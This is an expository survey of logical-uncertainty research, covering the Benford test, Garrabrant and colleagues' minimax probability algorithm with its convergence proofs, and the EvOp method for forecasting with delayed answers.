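Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that if a k-bit program can check the pattern, the squares of the prior's errors on the patterned bits add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4ᵏ. The sum of the errors themselves can grow without limit, though very slowly. When the sequence consists of questions followed by labels, and a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time bound, the bound on the sum of squared errors drops to about k³, ignoring constants and logarithms. For comparison, if a specialist with a 100-bit program gets every bit of a pattern right, the errors of subsequence induction on that pattern add up to at most 69.

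This answers Kosoy's question about the rate for exact patterns, but not her main objection. The new bounds still concern the next bit of a sequence that arrives in order, while the proposal updates on bits in the order someone finds the proofs.

Wei Dai, another reader, raised a problem that would remain even if the prior learned every regularity. A short program could search all proofs in Peano arithmetic up to a length of 10¹⁰⁰, print the correct bit for every sentence the search settles, and toss a coin for each of the others. No real proof search will ever get past that length, so this program would match every bit that anyone could feed to the prior. Few programs of similar length would do as well, apart from versions with a different limit. After enough updates, this program and those versions would have almost all the weight.

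The resulting forecasts are no use to a reasoner with limited time. For a sentence with a proof shorter than 10¹⁰⁰, the program's answer is correct but takes far too long to compute. For any other sentence, the answer is 1/2. This includes independent sentences and, unless a shortcut exists, "the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is 1", which should get about 30%. The updates cannot correct this, because every bit in the record comes from a sentence that the search settled, so the record contains no evidence about how to guess when the search fails. Dai considered using a human mathematician's probability estimates as the data instead, but expected the prior would then just single out that particular person among all programs.

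In reply, cousin_it suggested a prior that also favors fast programs, such as a speed prior. This would rule out the search up to 10¹⁰⁰, which takes about 2 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ steps and so would get a penalty of about 10¹⁰⁰ bits under S_Kt. But a shorter search would probably replace it. Checking all proofs of up to m bits takes roughly 2ᵐ steps, so the penalty is only about m bits, while a table of all the theorems the search finds could need exponentially many bits. The favored program might then search just far enough to cover the known answers and guess the rest by coin toss.

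## The Benford test and the minimax choice of a probability

A forecaster that searches for a proof and tosses a coin when the search fails would give "the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is 1" a probability of 1/2, not 30%. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this example into a test. Number the sentences of ZFC φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, as before, and let sₙ be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1". Suppose a program M gives sentence N the probability M(N). It passes the Benford test if

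M(sₙ) tends to log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103 as n grows.

The test concerns a limit because a program that searches through all proofs will eventually settle any single decidable sentence. As Garrabrant explains, the questions therefore have to get harder as the program gets more time. The time allowed depends on an increasing function T(N), which can be anything between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. Even 3↑ᵏN steps are not enough to compute 3↑ⁿ3 once n is large, because the number of arrows in 3↑ⁿ3 grows with n while k is fixed.

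A program could pass the test by having log₁₀ 2 built in, but the aim is a program that arrives at this number by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also define a generalized test, which covers infinitely many lists with different probabilities, so no program can store all the probabilities.

The first version of the test, in a post by Garrabrant, used the numbers n↑ⁿn. When n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, so it begins with a 1 and the right forecast is a probability of 1. Using 3↑ⁿ3 instead removes these exceptions.

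### An unproved assumption

Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. Berger and Hill (2019) explain in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law* that a sequence obeys the law if the fractional parts of its base-10 logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithms of the powers of 3 are the multiples of log₁₀ 3, which is irrational. Hermann Weyl proved that the fractional parts of the multiples of any irrational number spread evenly, so the powers of 3 obey the law.

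That proof does not cover the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, which are a tiny selection of the powers of 3. Each has the form 3^(3^e) for some whole number e, such as e = 1 for 3↑3 = 3³ and e = 3 for 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷. Its base-10 logarithm is 3^e × log₁₀ 3. In base 3, multiplying by 3^e moves the point e places to the right, so the first decimal digit of 3↑ⁿ3 depends on the base-3 digits of log₁₀ 3 after place e. Proving that 30.1% of the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 begin with a 1 would require knowing how those digits behave at a very sparse sequence of very distant places.

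Mathematicians do not yet know how the digits of such numbers behave, even on average over all places. A number is normal in a given base if every block of digits occurs in it as often as in random digits. *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025) calls it a famous open problem whether a similar number, log₃ 2, is normal in any base. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, mathematicians suspect but have not proved that π is normal in base ten, although every possible block of 13 digits appears within its first 294.4 trillion digits.

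Whether Benford's law holds is also an open question for some simpler sequences that grow very fast. Cai, Hildebrand and Li (2018) note in *A Local Benford Law for a Class of Arithmetic Sequences* that it is only a conjecture for the numbers 2^(2ⁿ). According to Berger and Hill, no theory can decide whether it holds for 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on, where each number is one more than the square of the previous number.

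Proving that the first digits have the right frequency would not be enough, because the test also assumes that they have no pattern a fast program could use. The first digits of the powers of 3 have the right frequency but an obvious pattern. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (He, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2018) proves that this sequence contains only 6k + 3 different blocks of k consecutive digits. There are therefore only 63 different blocks of ten, whereas independent random digits would eventually produce all 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The last digits of 3↑ⁿ3 are even more regular, since all these numbers end in 7. *Graham's number stable digits* (Ripà, 2024) proves that Graham's number, a gigantic tower of 3s, shares its final digits with every taller tower of 3s, and calculates exactly how many.

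Garrabrant believes that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 have no usable pattern, and suggests that anyone who disagrees substitute another sequence they consider pseudorandom. The general theorem does not depend on this example, but without the assumption about the digits, nobody can prove that the algorithm passes the Benford test.

### Irreducible patterns

To state the assumption exactly, let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers with two properties:

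- ZFC proves or refutes every sentence whose number is in S.
- Some program Z recognizes the members of S, and takes at most T(N) steps to accept a member N.

Now take any program W, which has a description of K(W) bits, and let S′ contain the members N of S that W accepts within T(N) steps. If S′ has at least m members, let r(m, W) be the fraction of its first m sentences that ZFC proves. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a single constant c such that

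|r(m, W) − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

for every program W and every m ≥ 3 for which S′ is large enough. (The logarithms here are natural ones, and m starts at 3 because log log 2 is negative.)

W serves the same purpose as the checking rules in the section on calibration. Like them, it needs a time limit, because with unlimited time it could accept theorems and nothing else.

The factor K(W) allows for chance deviations. There are up to 2ᵏ programs of k bits, so even on real coin tosses some long programs will happen to select an unusual run. A program could also store the numbers of 100 true sentences and accept only those, which gives a frequency of 1. If p is 0.301 and c is 1, the inequality permits this frequency for any program longer than 6 bits, and a program that stores 100 numbers is far longer.

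The square-root term comes from Khinchin's law of the iterated logarithm. When a coin lands heads with probability p, the frequency of heads after m tosses typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). But if the tosses continue forever, the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√m. The law gives the exact size of these rare excursions. For p = 0.301, the difference comes arbitrarily close to 0.649 × √(log log m)/√m infinitely often, but exceeds any larger multiple only finitely often. A bound that shrank faster would therefore exclude real coins. After a million tosses, 0.649 × √(log log m)/√m is about 0.001, while the definition with c = 1 allows a 10-bit program a difference of about 0.016.

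Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if independent coin tosses decided which sentences count as theorems, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The proof has to deal with all programs at once:

1. For a single program W, the law of the iterated logarithm gives a constant that is large enough except with some small probability ε.
2. For W to need a constant about 2^ℓ times as large, the frequency would have to make roughly 2^ℓ such excursions in succession. The probability of this is at most ε^(2^ℓ).
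3. At most 4^(2^ℓ) programs have at least 2^ℓ but fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) bits. The probability that any of them violates the inequality is therefore at most (4ε)^(2^ℓ).
4. For ε = 0.01, these probabilities add up to about 4.2% over all values of ℓ. A larger constant c makes ε smaller and brings the total as close to 0 as we like.

Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence is random if its frequencies stay the same in every subsequence that an admissible selection rule picks out. *On the Design of LIL Tests for (Pseudo) Random Generators* (Wang, 2014) recounts Jean Ville's objection that, for any countable set of rules, some sequence satisfies this definition but breaks the law of the iterated logarithm. In an example from *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), the share of 1s never falls below one half, whereas in real coin tosses it would do so repeatedly.

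The definition of an irreducible pattern answers only part of Ville's objection. It limits the size of the differences from p but does not require them to occur in both directions. The theorem does not need a complete definition of randomness, since it uses the inequality only as a necessary condition. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that any reasonable definition based on algorithmic randomness would imply theirs. Wang's work gives some support for this by showing that the law of the iterated logarithm holds for every sequence on which no polynomial-time betting strategy can win without limit.

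A program M passes the generalized Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern S with probability p, M(N) tends to p as N runs through S.

### Reference classes and challengers

We can forecast whether a sentence is true by using the frequency of true sentences in a class of similar ones. But each sentence belongs to many classes, and their frequencies differ. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues favors a class that has a short description and whose frequency stays the same in every subclass that a short, fast program can pick out. The algorithm chooses a probability directly, unlike the sampling method in the previous section.

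To forecast sentence N, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It considers the probabilities P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.
2. It finds all programs of at most log N bits that accept the number N within T(N) steps. Each of them can serve as a reference class X or as a challenger Y, which picks out part of a reference class.
3. For each pair X and Y, it goes through the numbers i from 1 to N that both programs accept within T(i) steps. For each of these sentences, it searches for a proof or refutation for T(N) steps, and it stops counting at the first sentence that the search leaves unsettled. Q is the number of sentences settled before that point, and F is the fraction of them that are theorems.
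4. It gives each combination of X, Y and P the score

 B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q)) ).

5. For each P and each Y, it finds the X with the lowest score. The Y for which this lowest score is highest determines the final score of P. The algorithm outputs the P with the lowest final score.

In one line, the output is the P that minimizes

max over Y of ( min over X of B(X, Y, P) ).

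The choice is minimax because it makes the worst result over all challengers as small as possible. The algorithm may use a different X against each Y.

The score depends on description length in two ways. A long X always has a high score, which prevents the algorithm from choosing an elaborate class to fit the known answers. When Y is long, the score divides the error by a larger number, because long programs can pick out misleading subclasses by chance. The score measures calibration by |F − P|, the difference between the observed frequency and the forecast. The factor √Q/√(log log Q) scales this difference relative to the largest deviation expected after Q coin tosses. The running time limits T(i) and T(N) are not part of the score, but they determine which programs the algorithm considers and how many known answers it has.

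Suppose X has 30 bits and Y has 10, and 30.1% of the settled sentences that both accept are theorems. The table shows the scores for a forecast of P = 0.5, where |F − P| = 0.199.

| Settled cases Q | Length term K(X) | Error term for P = 0.5 | Score of P = 0.5 | Forecasts with a score of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 30 | 1.3 | 30 | 0 to 1 |
| 10⁶ | 30 | 12.3 | 30 | 0 to 0.787 |
| 10⁸ | 30 | 116.6 | 116.6 | 0.250 to 0.352 |

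After a million settled cases, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.301 still have the same score, although nobody would attribute such a difference to chance. The error term exceeds 30 only after about 6.25 million cases. If Y had 100 bits instead of 10, it would take about 685 million cases.

The published program keeps the lowest P when several have the same score. If this pair were the only one, the program would therefore output 0 after a million cases and about 0.25 after a hundred million. The score is good enough to prove a theorem about the limit, but it uses the evidence very inefficiently.

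### Why the forecasts converge

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognizes its members. The proof that the forecasts tend to p has two parts. The first uses Z as the reference class X, and the second uses it as the challenger Y.

**Lemma 1.** There is a constant C such that, for every large enough N in S, some P has a final score below C.

Let P be p rounded down to a multiple of 1/N, and take X = Z. For any challenger Y, the settled cases are members of S that Y accepts, so the definition of an irreducible pattern applies with Y in place of W:

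|F − p| < c × K(Y) × √(log log Q) / √Q.

Rounding adds at most 1/N to this difference. Since Q is at most N, 1/N is at most 1/√Q, and this is at most K(Z) × K(Y) × √(log log Q)/√Q. Together these bounds give

|F − P| < (c + K(Z)) × K(Y) × √(log log Q) / √Q.

The error term is therefore below C = c + K(Z) for every Y. The length term K(Z) is also below C, so B(Z, Y, P) is too. The algorithm may find a better X than Z for some challengers, which can only lower the score.

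**Lemma 2.** For every ε > 0, once N in S is large enough, every P that differs from p by at least ε has a final score of at least C.

When Y = Z, any X of C bits or more scores at least C because of its length, which leaves finitely many shorter programs. Some of these accept only finitely many members of S, so they drop out once N is large. Each of the others accepts infinitely many members of S, all of which ZFC proves or refutes, so the number Q of settled cases grows without limit as N and T(N) grow.

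For such an X, the definition applies with X in place of W:

|F − p| < c × K(X) × √(log log Q) / √Q.

Since P is at least ε away from p, |F − P| is at least ε minus the right-hand side. The error term is therefore at least

ε × √Q / (K(Z) × √(log log Q)) − c × K(X)/K(Z).

The part with ε grows without limit, while the part subtracted from it stays below c × C/K(Z). The error term therefore eventually exceeds C for each of the finitely many short programs X. No reference class can then give P a score below C against the challenger Z.

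**Theorem.** The algorithm passes the generalized Benford test.

Lemma 1 implies that for large N in S, some P has a final score below C. The algorithm outputs the P with the lowest final score, so the output's score is also below C. Lemma 2 then implies that the output is within ε of p. Since ε can be any positive number, the forecasts tend to p. If the sentences about the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀ 2, the algorithm also passes the original Benford test.

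### Cost and speed of convergence

The algorithm's running time is at most of the order of

T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N).

The factor N⁴ comes from the about N probabilities P, at most about N programs X, at most about N programs Y and up to N earlier sentences to check. Simulating T(N) steps of another program takes about T(N) × log T(N) steps. Garrabrant only wanted to show that the program's running time is not far above T(N), and did not try to make the program efficient.

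Even small programs and small N can require an enormous amount of computation. The algorithm first includes 30-bit programs when log₂ N reaches 30, at an N of about a billion. Even with the smallest permitted time limit, T(N) = N, the formula then gives more than 10⁴⁶ steps for one forecast, which would take more than 10²⁰ years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 conference version that the running time is impractical.

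The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. The proof relies on the constant c, which nobody knows for a given pattern. Its argument also applies only after the search has settled enough cases for every short X, and how long that takes depends on the pattern.

The wait would be very long for the Benford sentences. Only two are settled, both false, because the only known first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 are the 2 of 27 (n = 1) and the 7 of 7,625,597,484,987 (n = 2). Settling 6.25 million of them would require finding the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 for every n up to 6.25 million, which is infeasible even for n = 3.

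A person arrives at 30% without any of these cases, by noticing that 3↑↑↑3 is a power of 3 and using the frequency for that much larger class. The algorithm can consider the same class, but it can also consider a program X that recognizes only the Benford sentences. With two settled cases, the error term for this X is tiny whatever P is, so its score is its length. No P can then have a final score much above that length, so the larger class cannot rule out even P = 0.9. The theorem guarantees a forecast near 30% for sufficiently large n, but it gives no reason to expect one for 3↑↑↑3.

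The guarantee covers only lists with one fixed probability. It does not apply when the frequency of true sentences falls slowly, as the frequency of primes does among larger and larger numbers. About 7.8% of the first million whole numbers are prime, and this share tends to 0, but much more slowly than the inequality allows for p = 0, so a list like this is not an irreducible pattern for any p. Subsequence induction has a regret bound on such lists, but it requires each answer before the next question. The minimax algorithm works with delayed answers, but it has no comparable bound on its total loss.

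### Unsettled sentences in the record

In step 3, the algorithm stops counting at the first sentence that its search does not settle. *Benford Test with Gaps* explains that this avoids a bias when the length of the shortest proof or refutation depends on whether the sentence is true. Suppose 30% of the sentences on a list are true, and every refutation takes a thousand steps to find but every proof takes a million. If the algorithm counted all the sentences it could settle in a thousand steps, it would count only false ones, and F would be 0. By stopping at the first unsettled sentence, it counts an unbroken run from the start of the list, with true and false sentences in their proper proportions.

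The disadvantage is that a single independent sentence can stop the count forever. If every hundredth sentence on a list is independent, Q never exceeds 99, and the algorithm learns almost nothing from the list, even though it could settle 99% of the sentences. The algorithm also cannot distinguish an independent sentence from one that just needs more time. The definition of an irreducible pattern therefore requires ZFC to prove or refute every sentence on the list.

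*Benford Test with Gaps* proposes a version of the Benford test for lists that look as if a random process had made each sentence provable with probability p, refutable with probability q and undecidable otherwise. The forecasts would have to approach the range from p to 1 − q. If all three outcomes have probability 1/3, any forecasts that end up between 1/3 and 2/3 would pass. According to the post, no algorithm was known to pass this test.

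It might seem better to require forecasts of p/(p + q), the frequency of theorems among the decidable sentences. In the example this would be exactly 1/2. But the post sketches a proof that no program M can always meet this requirement:

1. Start with a list on which the three outcomes each have probability 1/3. Change the undecidable sentences so that the sentence at place n becomes provable if M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times, and otherwise stays undecidable.
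2. Suppose M outputs a probability below 3/5 only finitely often. Then only finitely many sentences change, so M's forecasts must tend to 1/2. But 1/2 is below 3/5, so M would output such probabilities infinitely often, which is a contradiction.
3. Suppose instead that M outputs a probability below 3/5 infinitely often. Then all the undecidable sentences become provable, so 2/3 of the list is provable and the rest refutable. M's forecasts must tend to 2/3, which is impossible if they keep falling below 3/5.

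### Independent statements and two questions

Garrabrant and colleagues study how the algorithm treats a single sentence ψ by using the list ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. These sentences are all equivalent, but each has a larger number than the one before, so the algorithm gets more time for it. The algorithm converges to a probability P(ψ) on ψ if its forecasts along this list tend to P(ψ).

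If ψ is a theorem, every sentence on the list is a theorem, and the list is an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The forecasts therefore tend to 1. If ψ is refutable, they tend to 0 for the same reason. This guarantee is modest because the time limit eventually becomes long enough to find a proof or refutation of ψ itself.

If ψ is independent of ZFC, the search never settles any sentence on the list, so Q stays at 0 for that class. The theorem then gives no information, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not know whether the forecasts converge at all. They end the 2015 paper with two questions:

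- Is there a program that passes the generalized Benford test and also converges to some probability P(ψ) on every sentence ψ?
- Is there such a program for which these limits P(ψ) are also coherent?

The two requirements do not contradict each other. As Garrabrant points out, the generalized Benford test concerns only provable and refutable sentences, while the additional requirement for convergence to a coherent P concerns only independent ones. If a program could identify the independent sentences, it could use this algorithm for the decidable sentences and a method like Demski's for the others. No program can do that, so a single method has to meet both requirements. *Benford Test with Gaps* suggests that these algorithms fail to be coherent partly because they stop at unsettled sentences.

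MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that Garrabrant's group had one method for inductive coherence and another for learning from delayed answers, but still had no method for both. The second method applies a minimax choice to forecasters instead of probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues later developed the logical inductor, which assigns probabilities that become coherent in the limit and also learns frequencies like those in the Benford test.

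## Learning when the answers arrive late or never

EvOp, the algorithm that applies a minimax choice to forecasters instead of probabilities, is meant for delayed answers. Harder questions take longer to settle, so a forecaster has to make many predictions before it learns whether an earlier one was right. Suppose that question n takes 2ⁿ steps to settle, and that a program works through the questions in order while the forecaster spends 1,000 steps on each forecast. After a million forecasts, the program has run for a billion steps and settled 28 questions, and after a billion forecasts it has settled 38. Delayed answers are level 2 of Garrabrant's three levels of difficulty, or level 3 if some never arrive.

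Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, describes the task that he and his coauthors had in mind. All programs run in parallel, and the forecaster sees each result as it appears, for example that program 37 has stopped with output 1. The forecaster has to learn from these results to predict the outputs of programs that finish much later.

Many of the unanswered questions may depend on the same unknown fact. For example, mathematicians knew dozens of statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who gave probabilities to all of them before November 2026 was making the same guess dozens of times.

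### One coin, many predictions

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, give an example of how much trouble late answers can cause. A forecaster predicts a series of fair coins. It predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on, making 10^(k−1) predictions for coin k. It sees how each coin landed only after making all its predictions about that coin. What it has seen gives no information about the current coin, so the best forecast is always 1/2. The forecaster competes with two gamblers, one that always gives heads probability 1 and one that always gives heads probability 0.

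Suppose that the first three coins fall tails, tails, heads. The table shows the squared losses.

| Forecaster | Coin 1 (tails, 1 prediction) | Coin 2 (tails, 10 predictions) | Coin 3 (heads, 100 predictions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 | 27.75 |
| Always heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Always tails | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The gambler on heads was wrong about two of the three coins but has lost much less than the honest forecaster. If the fourth coin lands tails, the loss rises to 1,011 for the gambler on heads and 277.75 for the honest forecaster, and the gambler on tails then has the lowest loss, at 100.

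No forecaster can keep its average regret near zero against both gamblers. Let N be the number of predictions up to the end of coin k.

1. A forecaster that gives heads probability p has an expected squared loss of 1/4 + (p − 1/2)² on a fair coin it has not seen. Its expected total loss is therefore at least N/4, whatever its method.
2. The last coin accounts for more than nine tenths of the N predictions. One of the two gamblers gets all of those right, so its total loss is below N/10.
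3. The expected regret against the better gambler is therefore more than N/4 − N/10, or 15% of N. This holds at the end of every coin, so the average cannot tend to zero.

A forecaster may get lucky for a while and lean toward the side each coin lands on. But with fair coins it will lean the wrong way infinitely often, and each time its regret at the end of that coin will be at least 12.5% of N.

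A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) believed that the honest forecaster's regret does vanish in expectation. This is right if we choose the rival before the coins are tossed, because each gambler loses N/2 on average and the honest forecaster only N/4. But Garrabrant and colleagues define regret against whichever rival turns out to have done best.

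Regret against the luckiest rival matters in practice because a mixture weights forecasters by their actual losses. Another reviewer asked why the paper didn't use an exponentially weighted average, in which a forecaster's weight shrinks exponentially with its past loss. Soares replied that this method fails on the coins. Suppose all three forecasters start with equal weights and each unit of loss divides a forecaster's weight by e ≈ 2.718. After tails, tails, heads, the gambler on heads has e^16.75, or about 19 million, times the honest forecaster's weight. In all 1,000 predictions of the fourth coin, the average then gives heads a probability of almost 1. Its expected loss on those predictions is about 500, while the honest forecaster loses 250.

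Giving later predictions less weight can remove the gamblers' advantage, but the right weights depend on the environment. Here, weights proportional to 1/n for prediction n work because they give each coin about the same influence. But if the forecaster has to make 10^(10^k) predictions about coin k, each coin again outweighs all the earlier ones together, even with the same weights. Garrabrant and colleagues object that choosing the weights to suit each environment would amount to building in the right forecaster from the start.

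### How EvOp compares forecasters

EvOp, short for "eventually optimal predictor", counts a prediction only if the forecaster made it after seeing the answer to the last prediction that counted. A gambler can then no longer profit a hundred times from one lucky coin. For squared loss, it works as follows:

1. Put the forecasters in a list, which may be infinite. Forecasters may abstain on some questions.
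2. Take two forecasters, i and j, and a whole number m. Find the first question on which their probabilities differ by more than 1/m, and wait for the answer. Then find the next such question asked after that answer arrived, and continue in this way.
3. For each of these test questions, subtract forecaster j's loss from forecaster i's, and then subtract a further ε/m², where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Call the sum R(i, j, m). If m = 0, there are no test questions and R is 0.
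4. The worst score of forecaster i is the largest value of i − j − m + R(i, j, m) over all j and m.
5. Among the forecasters that do not abstain on the current question, copy the one with the smallest worst score.

Lower scores are better. The term −j means that a rival far down the list needs stronger evidence to raise a forecaster's score, and −m does the same for a rival that relies on small differences. The term +i ensures that only finitely many forecasters have a worst score below any given limit. The deduction of ε/m² slightly favors the forecaster under test, so a rival needs more evidence if that evidence takes longer to accumulate.

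In the coin example, only one prediction per coin counts. After the coins land tails, tails, heads, the honest forecaster loses 0.75 on the test questions and the gambler who bets on heads loses 2, so the honest forecaster is now ahead.

Suppose the list contains only these two, with the gambler first, and ε = 0.45. The gambler's worst score starts at 0 and the honest forecaster's at 1, so EvOp begins by copying the gambler. Their forecasts differ by 1/2, so m must be at least 3. With m = 3, the honest forecaster can raise the gambler's score above 1 only once R exceeds 5. Each coin adds 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 to R on average, so EvOp takes about 25 coins to switch to the honest forecaster, and by then it has made about 10²⁴ predictions.

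### Why the forecasts converge

Garrabrant and colleagues call a forecaster optimal if every question it forecasts is eventually answered and each of its forecasts minimizes the expected loss given the answers so far. They prove that if the pool contains an optimal forecaster for a list of questions, then the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss on those questions tends to 0 with probability 1. The proof compares how the worst scores of good and bad forecasters change over time.

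**The worst score of an optimal forecaster stays bounded.** If the right probability is p and a rival predicts q, the rival's expected loss is higher than the optimal forecaster's by (q − p)². The optimal forecaster's R against any rival therefore tends to fall, and only luck can raise it. For squared loss, a standard inequality limits the chance that R ever rises above a number Λ to e^(−2Λ). This bound would fail if one lucky guess could count many times, so each test question must come after the answer to the previous one.

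Even if the list contains infinitely many rivals, the chance that any of them is lucky enough to push the worst score of an optimal forecaster at place z above z is below 2.5%. For that to happen, some rival j must achieve an R above j + m, and the limits e^(−2(j + m)) add up to only 0.0245 over all j and m from 1 upward. The limit on the chance shrinks by a factor of about 7 each time the threshold rises by 1, so with probability 1, some finite bound on the worst score holds forever.

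**The worst score of a forecaster that keeps disagreeing with the optimal one grows without limit.** Suppose a forecaster differs from the optimal one by more than 1/m infinitely often. Its expected loss is higher by more than 1/m² on each test question, and the deduction offsets only ε/m² of that. Its score against the optimal forecaster therefore rises by at least (1 − ε)/m² per test question on average. In the long run, this rise exceeds the effects of luck and the fixed allowances for list position.

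The optimal forecaster's worst score is bounded, and only finitely many forecasters can have a worst score below that bound. If one of these keeps disagreeing with the optimal forecaster, its worst score eventually rises above the bound, so EvOp eventually copies only forecasters whose probabilities approach the optimal ones.

The reviews found gaps in the first version of this proof. According to Soares, his coauthor Jessica Taylor then supplied the missing steps.

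### What the theorem leaves out

Because forecasters may abstain, the theorem can apply to some questions in a list even when the others are too hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list that alternates between whether a given program eventually stops and whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. If a forecaster that assigns 10% to the digit questions and abstains on the program questions is optimal, EvOp's forecasts for the digit questions tend to 10%.

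The guarantee requires the pool to contain an optimal forecaster. If every forecaster is slightly wrong, all the worst scores can grow without limit, and the theorem doesn't determine which forecaster EvOp will copy. An internal reviewer for Open Philanthropy considered this assumption close to the conclusion: if one forecaster does well on both short and long computations, a learner can obviously generalize from the short ones. Soares agreed that the result was small but pointed to the coins, which standard methods cannot handle. Both points seem right. The exponentially weighted average fails on the coins even though its pool contains the optimal forecaster, but no theorem shows how to obtain such a pool.

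The condition that every answer arrives is also strong. If a list contains a few statements that are independent of the axioms and that no fast program can recognize, a forecaster that covers the whole list is not optimal in the required sense. If EvOp chooses an independent statement as a test question, it waits forever for the answer and never compares those two forecasters at that m again. A single independent statement can stop the minimax algorithm for the Benford test in much the same way.

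The paper's bound on the speed of convergence assumes a finite pool whose members answer every question. Garrabrant and colleagues write that to call such bounds weak "is an understatement". Each comparison lasts until the next disagreement occurs and its answer arrives, and the required number of comparisons grows logarithmically as the permitted chance of failure shrinks. If the answer to question t arrives at question 10t, 25 comparisons may last until question 10²⁵. If it arrives at question 10ᵗ, three comparisons may last until question 10^(10^10), and 25 until question 10↑↑25. If the questions concern all programs, the bound is infinite because some programs never stop.

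The theorem also does not apply directly to mathematics, where outcomes are fixed and "expected loss" has no obvious meaning. To address this, Garrabrant and colleagues turn to the theory of random sequences that Per Martin-Löf founded in 1966. In his definition, a sequence is random if it passes every computable test that a randomly generated sequence passes with probability 1. Both halves of the convergence proof concern properties of this kind, so they also hold for a fixed sequence that is random in Martin-Löf's sense. But a program can learn nothing useful from such a sequence, because no program can predict its bits better than by assigning each one probability 1/2.

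A useful definition would count a sequence as random relative to fast forecasters even if a slower program could compute it. The paper suggests requiring the sequence to pass every test that a forecaster in the pool can carry out, but it leaves the exact definition open. The polynomial-time betting strategies from the previous section do not quite fit, because the bettor sees each answer before the next bet. In the coin example, such a bettor would win every bet on a coin after the first, so the sequence would not count as random, even though 1/2 is the right forecast for anyone who has to wait for the answers.

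### Not falling behind forever

A weaker requirement than vanishing average regret is that the forecaster not keep falling further behind a rival forever. Garrabrant conjectured that long delays make even this impossible. In his setup, the forecaster has seen only the answers up to question log n when it predicts question n. It has two rivals, one that always gives probability 1/3 and one that always gives 2/3. It fails if its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of either rival by an amount that tends to infinity.

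*Another concise open problem* reports that Janos Kramer disproved the conjecture. The successful forecaster copies one of two rivals, with small deviations toward the other, and limits in advance how much loss these deviations can add. When the late answers show that it is no longer behind the first rival, it does the same with the second. Its excess loss may swing widely but does not tend to infinity. The method extends to any countable list of rivals with constant forecasts. A sketched argument shows that it doesn't extend to all rivals, since two that forecast 1/2 − 1/(n + 3) and 1/2 + 1/(n + 3) for question n can defeat any forecaster.

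The same post poses a related problem for cases where no forecaster is known to be optimal. Suppose there is a polynomial-time forecaster that no other polynomial-time forecaster beats by an ever-growing margin. The problem is to find an algorithm that, as it sees more answers, eventually names only forecasters of this kind.

### Research on delayed feedback

In other fields, delays are usually shorter. An advertiser may wait days to learn whether a customer bought something. If each answer arrives after exactly 99 further questions, we can run 100 copies of a predictor in rotation, so that each copy receives the answer to its last question before its next one. With a pool of 1,024 forecasters, each copy loses at most 10 bits more than the best forecaster on its share of the questions. The total regret is therefore at most 1,000 bits, compared with 10 bits when there is no delay.

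In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the outcomes but only adds to it when the outcomes are random. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) proves a lower bound for the adversarial case using a method much like the repeated coins, in which each loss is repeated throughout the delay so that many predictions depend on one answer.

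Later work measures the harm from late answers by the total delay D, which is the number of questions each answer is outstanding for, summed over all answers. An answer that has not arrived by the end counts as outstanding until then. If the learner eventually sees how every rival did, its regret over T questions is at most of order √(T + D), times a factor that depends on the number of rivals. The table shows √D as a share of T for about a million questions.

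| Delay | Total delay D | √D as a share of T |
|---|---|---|
| 99 questions | 9.9 × 10⁷ | 1% |
| √t for question t | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 2.6% |
| Repeated coins | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 64% |
| 2ᵗ for question t | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 71% |

For the two shorter delays, the share tends to zero as T grows. Delays may therefore grow forever, as long as they grow more slowly than t. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy pointed out that Joulani and colleagues had already allowed this, although the EvOp paper described earlier work as mostly limited to bounded delays. The share stays constant for the coins and for the exponential delays, which are the ones that resemble mathematics, so the bound isn't useful in either case.

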